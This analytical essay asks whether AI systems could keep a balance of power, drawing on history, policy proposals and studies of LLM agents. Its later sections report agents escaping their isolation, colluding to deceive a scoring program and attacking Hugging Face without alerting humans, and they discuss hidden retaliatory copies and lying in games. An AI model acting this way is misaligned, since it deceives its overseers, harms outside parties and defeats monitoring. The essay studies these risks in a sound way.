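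Hendrycks and colleagues would instead link each agent to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Agents would refuse to trade with any agent that had no human-backed owner. An AI system would have no standing of its own, whereas Brin wants AI systems to recognise and discipline each other, even after people can no longer follow what the systems do.

Neither kind of registration would make copies of an AI model compete with one another. France and Spain were at war within six years of Utrecht although both had Bourbon kings, but two copies of the same model might have much more in common than those kings did, and could combine without negotiating. Brin thinks AI systems will easily understand how to divide into separate units but may find it hard to keep those units "truly and sincerely" competing. A balance among them would need some equivalent of the renunciations of 1713 and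 a way to detect systems that had secretly combined.

### Defeat and restraint

A great power that lost a European war could usually expect to survive. For an AI system, defeat might mean deletion, or retraining to serve the winner's goals, so a losing system would have little reason to accept terms. Unlike a king, it could be copied and restored later, but a stored copy could not counter the victor's power without chips to run on. The victor could therefore keep a promise to preserve its rival and still dominate.

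MAIM meets this condition better than a war between AI systems would, because the saboteurs aim to disable a project and leave the state intact.

Conquest might also be unusually profitable for AI systems. Captured chips need no garrison, and the victor could run copies of itself on them at once, without the reforms that Qin needed to profit from conquered districts. To prevent smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that need regular authorisation and shut down if someone moves them without permission. Such chips would also be worth less to a conqueror, unless the conqueror controlled the authority that issued the permissions.

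Self-restraint by the winner would probably be the hardest condition to meet, as it was in Europe. Fénelon feared that a king's virtue would hardly outlast his reign. AI may have an advantage here, because a program does not age and its developers could try to build in limits that others can check. However, retraining may change a system's behavior as much as the succession of a new king changes a kingdom's.

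A winning AI system may also have less to gain from restraint than a king would. The king of Brome spares Arden partly because his own heir may be weak one day. Suppose a winner could take 10 from a weak rival now, but sparing it will save the winner 40 if their positions are ever reversed. Restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of a reversal is above one in four. Kings often had reason to fear one. An AI system that used its lead to improve itself faster than the others might reduce that chance to almost zero. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could keep its advantage for years, or even indefinitely, if it fully automated AI research.

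Brin can only hope that very intelligent systems will restrain themselves because they understand the benefits of competition. He argues that societies with dispersed power have been far more creative than those with a single ruler. He suggests that the apparent absence of alien civilisations may persuade AI systems that monopolies of power lead to stagnation. But he admits that a system already in charge would find it inconvenient to keep others strong enough to check it. To do so, it would have to value creativity more than its own security.

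### Whether fear would be enough

A realist could reply that most of these conditions are unnecessary. Waltz required only anarchy and the wish to survive. An AI system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it has been deleted. If one system threatened to control the rest, the others would have reason to resist, whether or not they recognised each other as members of a society. The strongest system would not need a sense of restraint if the others could do enough damage to deter it.

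AI systems might be better than states at convincing rivals that they would retaliate. Rivals may doubt a state's threat because its leader would have to decide, after an attack, whether retaliation was still worthwhile. An AI system could keep hidden copies of itself with instructions to retaliate, and let its rivals read the instructions without revealing where the copies were.

Retaliation requires a known attacker, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make some cyberattacks harder to trace. They also point out that training an AI model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. If retaliation is automatic, a small error could lead to destructive reprisals before any human could intervene. They call this a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 "flash crash", a stock-market crash that lasted a few minutes.

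Fear may well be enough to preserve a stalemate while no system can disable the others in a single attack. It is much less reliable once one system can do that, or can defeat the others one at a time. Qin's rivals had good reason to fear for their survival, but they still failed to unite against it in time.

### People outside the balance

Even a lasting balance among AI systems might not protect humans. Vattel's definition requires that no party can dictate to the others, but it doesn't protect those who are not parties. Rival AI systems could settle their differences in ways that harm humans, much as Russia, Prussia and Austria settled theirs by partitioning Poland.

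People could also lose control without an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies that rely on AI may outcompete those that do not. Managers and officers hand over more and more decisions, each for sensible reasons, until halting the systems would wreck the economy. This could happen as easily with several evenly matched AI systems as with one, and competition between them might hasten it.

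Brin wants people to keep influencing what counts as bad behaviour, and rewarding AI systems for exposing it would give people some power over them. But an AI system has little reason to expose a plot if it expects to gain more from taking part than from the reward. People can also only offer processing power as a reward while they control the chips.

People would not start out as helpless as Poland, though, because AI systems depend on power stations, factories and repair crews that people run. Wight's example of the Iroquois, who held the balance between the French and the English in North America, is more encouraging. A third party can protect itself if two rivals both need its help. This lasts only while there are at least two rivals and neither can do without the third party.

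### Law and property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose to bring humans and AI systems under the same private law. AI systems would have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, as corporations already can. The proposal is meant to protect humans, not to promote the welfare of AI. In the published version, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law is likely to trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would do both great harm.

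Contracts could change this by making peace more valuable. A forum summary of the argument, *Beyond Control*, gives the example of an AI system that trades a cancer cure for computing power to use for its own goals. In an invented example with numbers, each side chooses between peace and attack, and trade adds 10 to each side's payoff if both stay peaceful.

| Own choice | Payoff if the other side stays peaceful | Payoff if the other side attacks |
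|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 13 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, peace is better if the other side is also peaceful. *Beyond Control* calls cooperation the dominant strategy, but a dominant strategy would be best whatever the other side did, and attacking is still the better response to an attack. Each side therefore still needs some trust, but with trade it gains from peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will keep it.

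Property also gives an AI system something to lose, so a court can deter it with a fine. In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein compare this to how such rights reduce risk in domestic economies and international relations. The international comparison needs some caution, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Trade prevents war only while each side expects it to remain worth more than victory, and AI systems might one day need very little that people can sell them.

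Their argument concerns conflict between humans and AI systems, so applying it to order among many AI systems extends it. If those systems all held property under the same courts, each would have a reason to oppose one that seized another's chips, because the seizure would make its own property less secure. They would have a common interest in a rule, which is close to what Bull meant by a society. But Bull also thought that law depended on the balance of power, because a preponderant state has little need for reciprocity. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies because a government is stronger than either. If AI systems became stronger than governments, the courts would depend on the systems' willingness to restrain each other.

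Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone any decision on rights for AI. They warn that AI systems with property and votes could multiply until they outnumbered humans, and that granting these rights would be hard to reverse. The warning is strongest for votes, which Salib and Goldstein do not propose. Copying AI systems does not multiply their property as it would their votes. Ten copies of a system that owns $100 still have only $100 between them, although all ten can earn more.

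The earnings of AI systems could be the greater danger to a balance. Property law protects fortunes of any size, so the most productive system might lawfully buy enough chips to dictate to the rest. The governments at Utrecht dealt with a similar problem by overriding the ordinary rules of inheritance. A legal order for AI systems would need a comparable limit on what any one of them could own, set before any system became strong enough to refuse it.

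## What is known about norms among AI agents

A limit on what an AI system may own would achieve little if the system ignored it as soon as it could. Researchers have begun to study whether AI agents follow shared rules, mostly using large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. It helps to distinguish conventions, norms and self-restraint, although people often call them all norms.

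A convention is something everyone does because everyone else does it. Drivers keep to the right where others do because they don't want to crash, and they would do so even if nobody disapproved of driving on the left. A norm is a rule that others criticise or punish you for breaking. Jumping a queue saves time, so queues last only if people object. Self-restraint for the sake of an order means giving up a gain because taking it would damage an arrangement worth keeping. The king of Brome did this when he left the child's provinces alone. A jointly maintained balance needs self-restraint, so evidence that agents can form conventions gives only weak support to the idea that they could maintain such a balance.

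### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether conventions arise when nobody plans them. They tested four language models separately, using populations of 24 agents that were all copies of the same model. In each game, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

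Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one. A version with only two letters shows how this happens. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a first match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a first failure. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, which increases its lead.

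The letters did not have equal chances, even when individual agents showed no preference between them. The Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often in their first two games, but by the third they chose M about 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this bias.

Once a population had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent was a single agent in a population of 48. Some populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

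This experiment measures only convention. An agent that departed from the common letter hurt itself, and the others could not criticise or punish it. Agents that can agree on a letter might also agree on who should join a coalition, which was the difficulty in the example with five powers. But a ruler may gain by breaking a balance, whereas no agent in the letter game could gain by being different. It is also discouraging that a few stubborn agents easily changed some conventions, although a rule with a reason behind it might be harder to change than a letter.

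Critics dispute the result. They called it "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the same behavior would appear if the models were repeating accounts of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the original interpretation.

### Seven powers and one board

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, comes closer to the conditions of a balance of power. Seven players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The rules don't enforce promises, and a player can win only by taking territory from the others.

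Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had various language models each play 20 games of Diplomacy as France against six copies of one small model. After each round of talks, the players rated one another on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The ratings a player received typically fell as its forces grew, as one would expect if the others saw the strongest player as a danger.

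Giving a power a low rating is not the same as forming a coalition against it, however. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues rewrote a small model's instructions to urge constant attack, and the model, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. The other powers evidently failed to stop it in those nine games, but this may reflect the limited skill of small models more than any unwillingness to combine.

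OpenAI's o3 was an exception to the pattern in the ratings, because it built up large forces and remained well liked. Duffy and colleagues suspected that its friendships hurt its performance, since it might hesitate to take territory from allies. They compared it with another strong model, Kimi-K2, using a score that combines survival, territory and speed of victory. o3 led by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance.

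This is the closest the Diplomacy results come to self-restraint, but the resemblance is weak. Kimi-K2 may simply have gained more from talking. Even if o3 did hold back, it spared friendly powers, whereas the balance of power sometimes requires sparing a rival.

The evidence on promises is also mixed. Duffy and colleagues report that promise-making, scheming and betrayal appeared without special training. Models behaved consistently against similar opponents, but some changed their strategies dramatically against stronger ones. An agent that kept its promises because of a norm should keep them regardless of its opponent's strength.

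In a separate test, Turkey began the round as everyone's enemy and had to win the others over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to fairness, empathy or reason. The appeal to fairness should have had more effect if the listeners had shared a norm of fairness. However, the listeners were all copies of one small model, so the finding may not extend to other models.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts messages by tactic, such as reassurance, and *SPIN-Bench* (2025) runs Diplomacy games with and without negotiation to test planning and social reasoning. Neither the tactics in a message nor the final score can show why a player stopped expanding when it could have continued.

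### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests self-restraint more directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

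Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time, but this average can mislead. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A government is not following a norm of honesty if it keeps small promises so that others will believe its large ones.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After one side made a nuclear move or threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

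GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of the eight it played against them. Payne suspects that its restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He thinks the training made the model slower to escalate but did not stop it from escalating once it faced certain defeat.

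Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint. It tried to confine its strikes to military targets, and it never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice because random accidents in the simulation made some actions more extreme than the player had intended.

The rules of the simulation favoured aggression, however. The more aggressive side generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a side that gained enough won outright. A player that held back lost territory, and there was no later crisis in which its opponent might reciprocate. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of high risk. Payne replies that the same profiles produced very different behaviour in different models. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would still refuse every concession if the rules rewarded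 some.

Payne thinks these differences challenge Waltz, because players in the same position acted differently. But Waltz allowed for such differences, and Payne himself notes that GPT-5.2's defeats fit the realist prediction that rivals will exploit restraint.

The simulation had only two players, so it could not test whether others would ally against the stronger one. Payne recommends studying crises with several parties and alliances. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites his work, adds scenarios about arms control and non-proliferation, where governments agree to restrain themselves.

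### The incident at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provided richer evidence of norms than any of these games. OpenAI was testing its agents on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the records and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

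About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to deceive the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how that program worked.

The agents developed both conventions and norms. One agent created a mailbox, but no other agent used it. A few hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and others copied it. This was a convention, because an agent that ignored the mailboxes only made its own messages harder to find.

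Their rules about shared work were closer to norms. An agent could announce a "hold" to tell the others to leave something alone, and others could veto a plan. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file had gone silent and the file had disappeared. Another agent with a spare copy checked how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody vetoed the plan. In another case, an agent found that somebody had changed its work despite a hold. In its private reasoning, it called the culprit reckless or malign and planned to post a veto.

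These rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when it heard none. After agents posted messages under each other's names, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents did this, but METR found one that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

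Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of a passing score by running experiments that were likely to ruin them, because the results would help the rest. When one hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment. METR did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so they had less to lose, and they were helping allies who shared their aim. METR describes no agent that could have overpowered the others but chose not to, so the incident does not test self-restraint between rivals.

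METR's account also has limits. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

### When copies count as one party

METR estimates that 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. The agents understood each other's messages remarkably fast, even when the messages seemed to give too little context. METR suggests that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may already have had much of that context in common.

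The agents' similarity matters because a balance of power needs parties that will check one another. Of 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. According to Platformer, a technology news site, METR found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting humans, but none did so. Brin's plan relies on AI systems reporting each other's wrongdoing, but in this case more than a thousand agents could have reported the attack and none did.

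Such a plan can be much weaker if the AI systems are copies of one another. Suppose that five systems watch for plots and each has a one-in-five chance of failing to report one. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. If they are copies that always react in the same way, the chance is one in five, the same as with a single system.

Copies do not always act together. In Payne's simulation, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and a decisive victory by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. The simulation gave the two sides opposite aims, whereas the agents in July were all trying to get past the same scoring program. The number of parties therefore seems to depend on the agents' aims as well as on how many models there are. Copies with opposite aims can be rivals,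 and different models with the same aim can act as one party, as happened in July when the remaining 5 per cent of agents, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in.

Training may also explain the cooperation. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how much this contributed. If training was the main cause, a developer might be able to train agents to be less cooperative with unfamiliar agents.

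Copies of the same AI agent might find it easy to form a coalition but hard to limit it. In the example with five powers, each of the four weaker ones had to guess whether the others would join. If all four were copies and knew it, each could expect the others to choose as it did, and they would all join because resisting together would leave them better off than submitting. If they kept acting alike after their victory, together they would be the preponderant power.

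### Norms learned from human writing

Language models may not need to develop norms from nothing, because they are trained on human writing, which is full of them. Butterfield thought European rulers took generations to learn the idea of the balance of power, but a language model was presumably trained on Hume and Vattel, and it can explain why a victor should spare a defeated rival.

The incident at Hugging Face gives this argument some support. The agents used the human practices of vetoes, ownership, precedent and apologies, and some wrote about fairness to the others. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another continued its intrusion but avoided tampering with machines in use. The agents also did not email a researcher to ask for access to private data, because of ethical objections. GPT-5.2's attempt to spare civilians in Payne's simulation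 also resembles a rule from the human laws of war.

Most agents that recognised a rule broke it anyway. METR found that many of them knew the attack was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, yet these doubts very rarely affected what they did. European ministers also invoked standards they did not keep, but they were often trying to persuade somebody. The agents expressed their doubts in private reasoning, so the doubts are harder to dismiss as propaganda. But the written reasoning may have had little to do with what caused the action, a problem Payne discusses for his own results.

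Payne found something similar with the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief since 1945 that no state should use nuclear weapons. The models treated first use as an important step but not a forbidden one, and their reluctance was mostly limited to total war. He suggests that they may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or that they learned from Cold War strategists who wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If they learned it from the strategists, human writing is a doubtful source of restraint, since it contains arguments for breaking a norm as well as the norm itself.

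The rules that most affected the agents' conduct in July were those they had made for each other. Within the group, they waited for vetoes and kept promises, but they also broke into an outside company. European rulers similarly recognised each other's rights while dividing up other people's land. Norms among AI agents could therefore become quite strong without protecting anyone outside the group.

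### What simulations cannot show

As far as anyone knows, losing a game of Diplomacy has no consequences outside the game that matter to a language model, whereas a real defeat might mean deletion. Agents might show more or less restraint when the danger is real. An agent may also guess that it is in a test and behave differently because of it.

The experiments are also small and short. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to draw firm statistical conclusions about all of his findings, and that newer models may behave differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 and never mixed models in one population. Even the agents in July had only days to learn whether others would return a favour, whereas European rulers had generations.

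A researcher can run the same simulation many times with and without a rule against preponderance, while a historian cannot rerun the eighteenth century without the doctrine of the balance. A useful test would involve several different models, let one become strong enough to dominate the others, and give it reason to expect that no one could stop it. If it still held back, the researcher could change the rule, the rewards or the chance of a later reversal to find out why. None of these studies has done this. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because a model that follows a rule in its instructions may only be obeying whoever wrote them.
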